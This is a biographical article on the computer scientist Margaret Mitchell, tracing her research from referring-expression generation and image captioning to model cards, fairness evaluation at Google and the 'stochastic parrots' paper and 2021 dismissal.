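# Margaret Mitchell: from computational linguistics to chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face

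## How people describe what they see: education and early research, 2001–2016

Margaret Mitchell (born 1983) is a computer scientist best known for her work on the documentation of AI systems and the biases they pick up. She founded Google's Ethical AI team in 2017, lost her job there in 2021, and is now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Before 2017, she spent more than ten years studying how people choose words for a thing in front of them and how to make a computer choose similar ones.

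A machine learning model is a program that makes predictions from statistical patterns in a set of examples, called its training data. A model that recognises dogs in photographs, for instance, has learned from labelled photographs. A language model is a machine learning model that learns from text to predict which words come next, which lets it write. Natural language generation is the broader task of making a computer produce text from data, images or other input. It is older than today's language models, and when Mitchell came to it in the early 2000s, much of the field still relied on rules that researchers wrote by hand.

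### The large red ball

Mitchell studied linguistics at Reed College in Portland, Oregon, from 2001 to 2005, with psychology as a second field. Her senior thesis was "On the Generation of Referring Expressions". A referring expression is a phrase that picks out one thing for a listener, such as "the large red ball". In the short biography *Margaret Mitchell* (2024), Bidon describes the thesis as a critique of the problem of generating human-like references, covering its linguistic, psychological and computational sides.

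The standard method was Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter's incremental algorithm, which they described in full in 1995. It goes through the target's properties in a fixed order and keeps each one that rules out at least one remaining rival object. It stops when no rivals remain.

For example, the target might be a large red ball beside a small red ball and a small blue cube. "The large ball" is enough to identify it, since nothing else there is large. If the algorithm considers colour before size, it selects "red" because that rules out the blue cube, then "large" because that rules out the small red ball. With the noun added, the result is "the large red ball". "Red" is then redundant, because "large" would have excluded the cube too, but the algorithm never removes a word it has already chosen. If it considered size first, it would produce "the large ball".

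People also add redundant words, so this redundancy is not obviously a fault. Mitchell, van Deemter and Reiter (2013), in *Generating Expressions that Refer to Visible Objects*, cite experiments going back to the 1970s in which children and adults add words that don't help distinguish the target from the objects around it. Speakers add an unnecessary colour far more readily than an unnecessary size. *When redundancy is useful* (2019), a later study of the same habit, argues that the extra words only look wasteful and are useful to communication.

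The incremental algorithm can sound human, but someone has to choose the order in which it tries properties. In *Generation of Referring Expressions*, Van Deemter, Gatt and colleagues (2011) compared its output with descriptions they collected from people, and found that how well it did depended heavily on which property it tried first. It also produces only one phrase per scene, while people describe the same ball in different ways.

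Mitchell had already objected to the method as a master's student at the University of Washington. In an April 2008 entry on the university's *Lab member thesis topics* (2008), she noted that the method takes its idea of naturalness from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, under which a cooperative speaker gives, roughly, as much information as the listener needs and no more. She called those maxims "prescriptive, not descriptive". She planned to mine text, probably from the *Wall Street Journal*, for the adjectives people actually prefer, and to build a new algorithm on that ordering. Scott Farrar and Emily Bender (later a co-author of the paper behind the 2021 dispute) advised the finished thesis, "Towards the Generation of Natural Reference". By Bidon's account, it contained an algorithm for human-like descriptions and a method for ordering the words before a noun, since English speakers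 say "large red ball" and hardly ever "red large ball".

Biographies disagree about the dates of her last two degrees. For the master's, Bidon gives 2007 to 2008 and other accounts give 2009. Mitchell's own 2010 paper lists the thesis under 2008 but doesn't show when the university conferred the degree. For the doctorate, some accounts give 2012 and others 2013. The Org's *Margaret Mitchell*, a career listing, gives November 2012 as the start of her next job, so she probably finished the doctorate in 2012 and graduated in 2013.

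### Eighteen people and a board of craft supplies

Mitchell did her doctorate at the University of Aberdeen under Kees van Deemter and Ehud Reiter, whose algorithm she had criticised. Her thesis, "Generating Reference to Visible Objects", examined how people describe things they can see and whether a program could describe them the same way. The three wrote papers together on this work in those years.

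Mitchell, van Deemter and Reiter began by studying spoken descriptions. In their 2010 paper, *Natural Reference to Objects in a Visual Domain*, they criticized earlier experiments for using drawings of simple objects and typed answers. They put 51 real craft objects on a board, including pom-poms, pipe-cleaners, beads and feathers, and gave 20 Aberdeen residents pictures of faces made from them. Each participant had to explain aloud, to an imagined listener, how to build the faces, without being told that the study was about reference. After dropping two recordings, the researchers had 18 speakers and 505 first references to single objects.

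About a quarter of those references (122) used a vague size word such as "big" or "thick". Two gave exact measurements, both from the same person. Eleven picked out an object by one of its parts, like the bead "with a hole in the center", and half of the participants did this at least once. Sixteen compared the object to something that was not on the board, including one that described a pipe-cleaner as looking like a fluffy caterpillar. Existing algorithms could do none of this because they worked from a list of ready-made properties.

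To account for the caterpillar, Mitchell and colleagues proposed giving the computer a store of prototypes, which are typical examples of each kind of thing with their typical properties. A prototypical banana is yellow and a prototypical dog has four legs. The proposal also predicts that people will mention a property when it is unusual, so they call a dog with three legs "three-legged" but don't call an ordinary dog "four-legged". The proposal rests on little data, and the researchers called the work exploratory and limited its conclusions to objects in a visual scene. But the idea that people leave normal properties unmentioned matters a good deal for later work.

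The next step was to build an algorithm. Size needed its own treatment because a photograph gives a program heights and widths in pixels, and deciding whether to call something "tall" takes further reasoning. *Two Approaches for Generating Size Modifiers* (Mitchell, van Deemter and Reiter, 2011) dealt only with this problem. The 2013 paper then made that work part of the Visible Objects Algorithm. While the incremental algorithm picks words that rule out other objects, the new one picks words a speaker is likely to use, partly at random, so that its descriptions vary between runs as people's do.

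Each property has a probability, α, equal to how often people mentioned it in the training data. Colour's was about 0.9, and size's lay between 0.4 and 0.7. Colour and size get their chance first, side by side. Any later property has its probability multiplied by a penalty for length:

γ = 1 / (λ × number of properties already chosen)

The researchers set λ at 5, so one word already in place cuts the chance of another to a fifth. The first word has no penalty. Finally, the algorithm compares the target with each other object of the same type and may add any property on which the two differ, this time with probability γ alone.

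In the example of the balls and the cube, with size at 0.4 and location and orientation left out, the steps produce "the large red ball" in about 47% of runs, "the red ball" in 43%, and "the large ball", the shortest correct phrase, in 10%. "The red ball" fails by the older standard because it fits two objects. Mitchell and colleagues accept this because people underspecify too. They call the output an "identifying description", meaning something true of the object that a speaker would find useful to say, whether or not it singles the object out.

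They tested it on two existing collections of people's descriptions of computer-generated scenes, GRE3D3 (balls and cubes) and the furniture part of TUNA. They compared it with the incremental algorithm and a graph-based one, which searches for the lowest-weighted set of properties that isolates the target. In each cell below, the first percentage is the average agreement between the properties the algorithm chose and those people chose, after pairing each output with the human description it fits best. The second is how often the algorithm's most frequent choice matched the most frequent human one.

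| Scenes | Visible Objects | Incremental | Graph-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE3D3, set 1 | 88.2 / 62.5 | 87.7 / 62.5 | 87.7 / 62.5 |
| GRE3D3, set 2 | 90.1 / 50 | 85.1 / 25 | 88.7 / 50 |
| TUNA, location allowed | 88.8 / 40 | 81.8 / 0 | 75.4 / 20 |
| TUNA, location discouraged | 86.1 / 40 | 81.6 / 100 | 66.0 / 20 |

On the first measure, the new algorithm leads everywhere, though narrowly in the first row. But that measure gives a program with varied output several chances to match, and the researchers say it is an open question whether this is fair. On the second measure, the algorithm leads once, ties for first twice and loses badly once. The samples are also tiny, so 40% on TUNA means two scenes out of five. The paper's claim to outperform its rivals is true on the first measure and doubtful on the second. The algorithm did show that a program which makes no initial attempt to rule anything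 out can come about as close to human descriptions as programs designed to rule things out.

The program still had no prototypes. The 2013 paper leaves unusual properties to future work, and Mitchell, Reiter and Van Deemter (2013) took them up separately in *Typicality and Object Reference*. The program also did not process images. The researchers typed in each object's colour, type and position because computer vision could not yet supply size reliably.

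### Language as a clinical sign

Alongside her degrees, Mitchell worked at Oregon Health & Science University. According to her biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she worked there from 2005 to 2012 on language processing for neurological disorders and communication technology for people who do not speak. A GoldLab Foundation speaker profile adds that the language processing work was aimed at detecting such disorders. She probably did not hold one continuous post, since DeepAI's *Margaret Mitchell* lists a research assistantship at the university from 2005 to 2007, then a job at Microsoft as a speech synthesis specialist, then a second university position in 2008 and 2009.

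From late 2012 she was a postdoctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins University's Human Language Technology Center of Excellence in Baltimore. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she worked on Bayesian modelling, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, and information extraction, which turns text into structured facts. IIT Gandhinagar's *Margaret Mitchell* page lists papers she wrote with Johns Hopkins researchers on labelling who did what to whom in a sentence when training data is scarce, and on inferring people's social roles from how they describe themselves.

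Mitchell's clinical interest continued after she left her job in Oregon. In June 2014, by then at Microsoft, she co-chaired a workshop in Baltimore with the computational linguist Philip Resnik and the psychologist Rebecca Resnik. Their preface to the proceedings of the *Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology* (2014) observes that clinicians already diagnose largely by analysing what patients say, and do it by hand. Many patients underreport their symptoms (the preface mentions active-duty soldiers), and many more never reach a qualified psychologist. A cheap automatic screen could help the family doctors who see most of these patients first.

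The organisers received 17 submissions and accepted 14, on subjects such as dementia, autism, suicide risk and signs of depression on Facebook. They put practising clinicians on the programme committee and had them respond to the talks, so that the engineers would hear what clinicians needed. The workshop became an annual event. For the 2015 meeting, Mitchell co-wrote a paper on the language of people with schizophrenia on social media, and another on a shared task in which teams competed to detect depression and post-traumatic stress disorder from Twitter posts.

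### Captions, questions and Seeing AI

Mitchell worked at Microsoft Research from 2013 to 2016. According to Bidon, she started in the natural language processing group, working on short summaries and conversation for the search engine Bing and the assistant Cortana, then moved in 2014 to a group concerned with cognition, where she worked mainly with images.

Unlike the Aberdeen algorithm, the captioning system of 2015 could start from an actual photograph. Hao Fang and eleven co-authors, Mitchell among them, described it in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*. It learned from photographs with captions that people had written, but nothing marked which part of a picture each word belonged to. The system therefore had to work out, for example, that pictures with "ball" in their captions tend to share a round region that other pictures lack. After learning such associations for common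 nouns, verbs and adjectives, it could list probable words for a new photograph. A language model trained on more than 400,000 captions then combined those words into many candidate sentences. Finally, the system scored how well each whole sentence fitted the whole image and returned the highest-scoring one.

Human judges compared the machine's captions with ones that people had written for the same pictures. They rated the machine's caption as equal or better 34% of the time, a strong result for 2015.

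A vague caption such as "a man standing in a room" is seldom wrong, but questions are harder to answer vaguely. That same year Stanislaw Antol and colleagues, again including Mitchell, released VQA (visual question answering), a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and ten million answers. The task is to answer a free-form question about a picture, such as what colour someone's eyes are or how many slices of pizza are left. Ten people answered each question, and a program's answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it.

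People scored about 83% on this test and the best program about 58%. Programs given only the question, without the picture, still got around half the answers right. People ask predictable questions about photographs, and the answers are predictable too, so a program could get much of its score by learning these patterns and ignoring the image.

The best-known product of this period is Seeing AI, a Microsoft phone app that describes text, people and surroundings aloud for blind and low-vision users. Bidon and the Berkman Klein Center say Mitchell developed the app, and the GoldLab Foundation says she led its development. Others call her the project's research lead. Microsoft has consistently presented Saqib Shaikh, an engineer who is blind, as the person who started and leads the project. It released the app to the public in July 2017, some months after Mitchell had moved to Google. "Research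 lead" fits these facts best, with Mitchell credited for the image description research and Shaikh's team for the product.

### What people leave out

The old Aberdeen observation became a practical problem in captioning. If speakers leave out whatever is normal, captions are a poor record of what is in a picture. People who photograph bananas rarely write "yellow", so a model that treats captions as complete labels is trained on thousands of yellow bananas marked as not yellow. In 2016 Ishan Misra, Lawrence Zitnick, Mitchell and Ross Girshick called this problem human reporting bias in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*. Their model separately estimates whether a thing is present in the image and whether a person would mention it if it were.

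The banana example extends to people. If writers put "doctor" for a man and "female doctor" for a woman, a model trained on their sentences will learn the assumption that a doctor is a man unless stated otherwise. In an interview that Google published on its blog while she worked there, Mitchell illustrated the connection with a story about her Great Dane, Wendell. During the six years she walked him, strangers kept telling her that he was a horse or that she should put a saddle on him. She took this as daily proof that people store prototypes and say predictable things because of them, and added that some of these things are inaccurate and perpetuate stereotypes.

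She prefaced the link to ethics with "looking back", and the caution is warranted, because a company's profile of its own AI ethicist can easily make her career seem more direct than it was. The Aberdeen papers of 2010 and 2013 treat prototypes and redundant words only as a matter of sounding natural, and neither mentions fairness. Even the 2016 paper treats reporting bias as noise that makes image classifiers less accurate.

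## Measuring whom a system fails: the Ethical AI team at Google, 2016–2020

Mitchell left Microsoft for Google in November 2016, and fairness became the main subject of her work there. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, an April 2021 article that draws on more than a dozen employees, former employees and academics, reports that in her first project she looked for ways to change Google's development methods so that its products would not disproportionately harm particular groups. Many employees already cared about the subject and welcomed the project. Others complained to human resources about Mitchell's personality. Mitchell says a human resources representative called her unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional, while Google says it found no evidence that anyone in the department used those words.

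In 2017 two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked Mitchell to manage them, and the group grew into the Ethical AI team. Timnit Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018 at Mitchell's invitation. Gebru was already well known for her research with Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial face-analysis products made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

Mitchell founded the team, and Gebru, who arrived about a year later, co-led it. Google's own profile of Mitchell uses the word "founded", as does an Alphabet Workers Union statement quoted in AIwire's *Google’s AI Ethics Flap Widens* (2021). Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg that it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google "was feeling particularly magnanimous".

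The team did its own research and advised Google on its products. Members told Bloomberg that Google took some of their advice and resisted some, but they described only the resistance in detail. In one case, Mitchell asked staff to write "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition", because the second term was less accurate and named a biometric technique that governments might soon regulate. Colleagues were reluctant, and Mitchell recalled that no one took the request seriously until she had people two levels higher repeat it.

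In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to use a public dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to study whether skin tone, or the use of a wheelchair or cane, affected how well software detected pedestrians. Google's lawyers asked the team to speak to Waymo first, Waymo's employees asked why the researchers were interested in skin colour, and the meetings went on for months. Waymo said that it uses a range of sensors and methods to reduce bias, and that it wanted any conclusions to be reliable. The study eventually went ahead, but Waymo would decide whether the researchers could publish it. Gebru also complained that Google served too few of the world's languages. The company answered that it had teams working on translation for 100 languages and on extending the work to 1,000.

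Gebru told Bloomberg that when persuasion inside Google failed, the team sometimes published a paper instead, and the outside attention led to changes within the company. Publishing later led to the dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, but it also spread the team's methods well beyond Google. Mitchell also co-founded Widening NLP, which works to bring more women and people from under-represented groups into natural language processing. She told Google's blog that the people involved in designing a system influence how it turns out.

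### An average can hide a failure

The team's best-known work relies on disaggregated evaluation, which reports a model's performance separately for each group or condition, not only as one average.

Suppose a hospital tests a program that looks for cancer in scans. The scans contain 1,000 cancers, and the program finds 900 (90%). It finds 760 of the 800 cancers in men (95%) but only 140 of the 200 in women (70%). Women have a fifth of the cancers but 60 of the 100 that the program misses. The 90% figure is correct, but it is close to the men's rate only because most of the cancers are in men.

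These percentages measure recall, the share of real cases that a program finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose the program also raises 190 false alarms in men and 35 in women. Its precision is then 80% for both sexes (760 of 950 alarms, and 140 of 175), so a hospital that checked only precision would see no difference between them. False alarms also frighten people and can lead to needless biopsies, but a second test will usually expose them. A patient whose cancer the program missed may go home without a second test.

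Such figures are uncertain when groups are small. With 200 cases, the women's 70% has a margin of error of about six points, so the gap is too large to attribute to chance. With 20 cases, the margin would be about 20 points, and the true figure could be from 50% to 90%.

### Training a model against an adversary

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) proposed a way to close a gap during training rather than only measure it. Deleting the sensitive trait from the data is not enough, because other information can reveal it. In the census records they used, for instance, the column for family relationships contains the values "husband" and "wife", which indicate a person's sex.

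Their method, adversarial debiasing, trains two models together. The predictor performs the main task, in this case predicting from a census record whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The adversary predicts the person's sex from the predictor's output. If it succeeds, the output contains information about sex, and training changes the predictor to make the adversary less accurate.

The adversary's other inputs depend on which kind of fairness the developers want. If it gets only the prediction, the goal is demographic parity, in which the model predicts a high income for the same share of women as of men. If it also gets the true answer, the goal is equality of odds, in which the model misses the same share of high earners in each sex and wrongly predicts a high income for the same share of everyone else. A model generally cannot satisfy both definitions at once, and Zhang and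 colleagues chose equality of odds for the income test.

Training adjusts the predictor's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step is:

change in weights = −η × (g − proj_h g − αh)

Here η is the step size, g is the gradient of the predictor's error (the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest), and h is the corresponding gradient for the adversary's error. The rule moves the weights to reduce the predictor's error (g), removes any part of that move that lies along the adversary's gradient (proj_h g), and adds a push that increases the adversary's error (αh). Without the middle term, a step that improved the predictor could also help the adversary. The number α sets the strength of the push, and the researchers increased it as training went on because the predictor otherwise tended to settle on a poor solution.

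They tested the result on about 16,000 people, with these error rates:

| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others wrongly labelled high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The rates for women and men became nearly equal, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%.

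The counts behind the percentages are less encouraging. The debiased model missed 263 high-earning women, only two fewer than the original, while it missed 222 more high-earning men and wrongly labelled 193 more women as high earners. The method produced the equality its designers asked for, but on missed high earners it did so almost entirely by missing more men. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the predictions are for. If a bank lent money based on them, more women would get loans, but nearly all the additional loans would go to women wrongly labelled as high earners.

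Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to word analogies, where the stereotypes are easier to see. To complete "he is to she as doctor is to ...", the ordinary model ranked "nurse", "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid" highest. After debiasing, the top four were "nurse", "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist". "Nurse" stayed because it was already the closest word to "doctor" in the data. The researchers proved that a predictor must meet the chosen definition of fairness if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough, but they noted that most neural networks don't meet the proof's assumptions and that the training is "hard to get right and often touchy".

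### What goes on a model card

Anyone considering the income model would want to see that table, but in 2018 developers had no standard place to put one. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that describes what a model is for, how well it works for different groups, and what its limits are. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. Mitchell has compared the cards to nutrition labels on food. The paper also draws on medicine and car safety. Since 1998, US regulators have required drug trials to report results by age, race and gender, and crash testers adopted female dummies only after researchers found that women suffered more serious head injuries in side impacts.

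A card begins with basic details such as the developer, date and version. It then describes the intended use and the uses that the developers advise against. They might write, for example, that a program is for black-and-white images only.

The section on factors covers whatever could change how well the model works, including groups of people, the instruments that record the input (a camera, say) and surroundings such as poor light. Developers list the factors they consider relevant, then the ones they tested, and explain any difference. This may be the paper's most useful requirement, because developers who follow it must write down which relevant groups they didn't test.

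In the metrics section of a model card, developers explain which errors they measured and why. The choice depends on whose interests they have in mind. The operator of a surveillance camera, for example, wants few misses, while the people walking past it want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers publish all the main error rates and say which ones they prioritized. If the model turns a score into a yes or no, the card should also include the cut-off.

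Two sections deal with data. In the one on evaluation data, developers name the datasets, explain why they chose them and describe how they prepared them. According to the paper, these should include datasets that outsiders can use too, and cover difficult cases as well as typical ones. Ideally, developers would describe the training data in the same detail, but companies can limit this to basic information when the data is proprietary.

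The results follow, first for each factor alone and then for combinations, with confidence intervals where possible. To explain the combinations, the paper describes a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in the factory. A table with one row for women and another for Black people would have hidden the problem in the same way.

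The ethical considerations section covers sensitive data, effects on matters such as health and safety, and possible harms, including those whose likelihood the developers could not work out. The last section lists caveats and recommendations, such as a group missing from the test data or a further test to run.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. One was for a model that detects smiles, which they trained and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They intended the model for tasks such as finding cheerful pictures or describing photographs to blind people, and advised against using it to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only how the faces looked. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong more often than for any other group. It also missed more smiles among men overall. Mitchell and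 colleagues acknowledged in the caveats that CelebA had no labels for race or skin type, although earlier research had linked both to errors, and that it divided gender into male and not male.

The other card was for a working product, the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, which Google's sister unit Jigsaw built to help moderators of online comments. It estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The testers put different identity words into the same template sentences and compared the scores. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". Real comments that mention these groups are often abusive, so a model can learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse. By version 5, the developers had made the results much more even, but they did this after users had noticed the fault and before anyone wrote the card. The example therefore supports testing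 by group more than it supports cards. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a card at launch could have exposed the problem sooner.

### What developers disclose when they have a choice

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" raises the main objection to model cards itself, which is that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". It says that any standard is unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon, and therefore recommends outside audits as well. Studies of actual cards have since found that developers leave out the parts that take the most work.

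OpenAI and the industry group Partnership on AI adopted model cards early, and Hugging Face built them into its model pages. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, or about 43%, had cards. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. But while 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, fewer than half of the cards had an evaluation section. Developers who did publish results tended to give averages over a whole test set, the practice that model cards were supposed to change.

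In an experiment by the same researchers, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and downloads then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. This suggests that a decent card takes little effort and may even attract enough downloads to justify it, but collecting test data for several groups and evaluating a model on them takes longer than 40 minutes.

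Model cards are more common now. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had one by August 2025, with a median length of about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found cards for 498. Three quarters included some safety information, but only 183 contained any of the researchers' keywords for harmful bias. Many safety sections gave general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and described no test.

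In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (2026), François, Mitchell and colleagues attribute the spread of cards to competition, because developers choosing between similar models trusted the providers who documented theirs. Nearly every popular model has a card, which fits this explanation. Another result from Chae and colleagues fits it less well: among those 500 models, they found no relation between the number of downloads and the amount of safety information. Competition seems to be enough to get companies to write cards, but not to complete them. How much a card contained depended mainly on which company wrote it.

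Comparing cards is also hard. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in their sample of documents, including 97 for usage information. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards they read, more than 90% covered the model's architecture and about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially.

The largest companies are not clearly becoming more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies an average of 40 out of 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier. Both the questions and the list of companies had changed, and these changes may explain part of the fall. But some companies had stopped publishing information they used to release, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

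Even honest developers face a newer difficulty. A smile detector gives one of two answers, but a language model can write anything, and its results depend on what the tester asks for. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had one model write about Christian and Muslim men and women in various jobs. When they asked it to continue a story, stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of the texts for every group. When they asked for a personnel memo, the rate was below 5% for every group. A developer could truthfully report either result on a card. Vladimirova and colleagues want developers to publish the prompts, the settings and how they treated refusals along with the score, which seems to be the minimum a reader needs.

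The EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began in August 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). California has a similar law. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects that such summaries leave out the practices and reasoning behind a dataset. The summaries also cover only the training-data part of a model card, so a company can publish one without testing its model on any group.

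The best recent argument for model cards concerns software that detects images of child sexual abuse. In April 2026 François and colleagues complained that none of the companies selling this software published model cards. They expected the objection that the information would help abusers avoid detection, and answered that abusers find weaknesses anyway. They also expected companies to point out that there was no shared test, since possessing the images is illegal in most countries. They answered that a trusted organisation could hold the test images and run the companies' models on them.

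In November OpenAI published a model card for its own detector. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlighted the results by race. The detector's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. As in the invented cancer test, the important number is recall. Mitchell and her co-authors praised OpenAI for publishing the gap and called on it to find the cause. They could not say whether competing detectors are better or worse, because the other developers publish no such figures.

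## The language-model paper and the 2021 dismissal

In September 2020 Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, the University of Washington linguist who had co-advised Mitchell's master's thesis, to ask whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. Bender hadn't, so they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of the Ethical AI team. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), the paper surveyed existing studies and reported no new experiments, and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring. Within six months Gebru and Mitchell, who led the team, had both lost their jobs.

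### What the paper argued

Language models were growing fast. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Switch-C, which Google researchers described in early 2021, had about 1.6 trillion. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked what the drawbacks of this growth were and whether it was necessary.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses the energy and money that large language models require. It cites an estimate that developing one model, including an automated search through many possible designs, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That case is extreme. A single training run of the basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. In another example, it took $150,000 of computing to raise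 a translation system's score by a tenth of a point, a price that shuts out most researchers. Bender and colleagues also argued that the people harmed by climate change are not the ones who benefit from the models. They wrote that the Maldives may be under water by 2100, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the country's language.

Their next concern was the training data. Even a huge collection of web text may not represent everyone. OpenAI had trained its model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Cleaning the data can make this worse. The developers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them sexual, and so also removed text that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation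 debt" for undocumented datasets that are now too large to document. They extended the thinking behind model cards by recommending that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document. Applied strictly, that rule would probably have prevented OpenAI from building GPT-3, its 2020 model, which was trained on 570 gigabytes of text.

Models trained on such text pick up its prejudices. Bender and colleagues cited one study in which BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and another in which models like GPT-3 produced abusive text from harmless prompts. One of their examples, the phrase "women doctors", is a case of the reporting bias that Mitchell had studied at Microsoft. If people publish what a biased model writes, the next model may be trained on that text. Testing catches only some of these biases, because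 a tester has to know in advance which groups to check, and those differ between cultures.

The paper's title comes from its argument about fluency. When people talk, they share a context and guess at each other's intentions. Bender and colleagues argued that readers do the same with a machine's text, and so find meaning in it that the machine never put there. They described a language model as a system that strings pieces of language together by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). They gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. They also worried that researchers were spending years on beating tests of language understanding with programs that, in their view, understood nothing.

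Four names appear on the paper: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a thin disguise for Mitchell. Google had demanded that its employees withdraw the paper or take their names off it, and she probably still worked there when the group finished the text. Bender's slides for a September 2021 talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credited Mitchell under her real name, along with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who are not on the byline. "The Aether" may be a joke about the anonymous objections from inside Google, since Gebru had titled her reply to them "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".

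### Dean's criticism and the reply

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, explained the company's objections in an email to staff on 3 December 2020, the day after Gebru's exit. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. Dean wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work that made them much more efficient, and bias but not recent methods for reducing it. He also wrote that the Google researchers had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although the company required two weeks for review.

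According to Vice, Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval the next day. Nobody disputes the one-day turnaround, but people disagree about whether the two-week review rule was real. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google enforced the rule unevenly, and colleagues made the same point in a published letter defending Gebru, citing data on internal reviews. The co-authors said they had shown the paper to others at Google. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing. Dean knew of it in October, when he told her he would "definitely learn from reading it".

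Dean's complaint about missing research is harder to judge, because the published paper is not the draft he criticised. Bender and colleagues were still consulting web pages for it on 21 January 2021. The final version covers ways of shrinking models and tools for measuring their energy use, but says little about reducing bias in existing models, so Dean may have been right about the draft. But authors usually deal with missing citations by adding them, and Gebru had asked how she could revise the paper, so his objection doesn't explain why Google wanted it withdrawn. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and its authors presented it on 10 March, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

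### The phrase in 2026

"Stochastic parrot" later became a common way to dismiss AI altogether. In March 2026 Mitchell objected to that use in an essay on Medium, "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". She wrote that the phrase describes language models, not AI systems in general. "Parrot" refers to the way a language model learns, by following a text piece by piece and earning a reward for predicting the next piece. The model recombines short spans of text according to what would probably come next, so "parrot" does not mean that it plays back whole passages. Chance plays a part in both this recombination and training.

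Mitchell says the phrase was meant to name an error in logic. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so when a program writes fluently, they conclude that it is intelligent. They then describe it with words such as "thought" and "understanding", which people developed for other kinds of things.

A critic can accept that fluency does not prove understanding and still reject the phrase "stochastic parrot." Besides warning against that inference, the 2021 paper made claims about what happens inside the program, and evidence can count against them. Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and that a model's text does not rest on any model of the world. Researchers have since found partly coherent internal representations of the subjects that some models reason about. Models in 2026 also produce new proofs in research mathematics, where a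 computer can check every step and reject an argument that is fluent but invalid. The paper's description of a system "haphazardly stitching together" words fits poorly with whatever produces those proofs.

Training has also changed. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), which criticises another author's use of "stochastic parrot", points out that predicting the next piece of text is only one stage of training, and that the later stages were still in early development when the phrase was coined. Mitchell could answer that the paper defined a language model as a system trained to predict text, so it made no claim about models with further training. That defence is sound, but it means the phrase applies to almost none of the models people now use.

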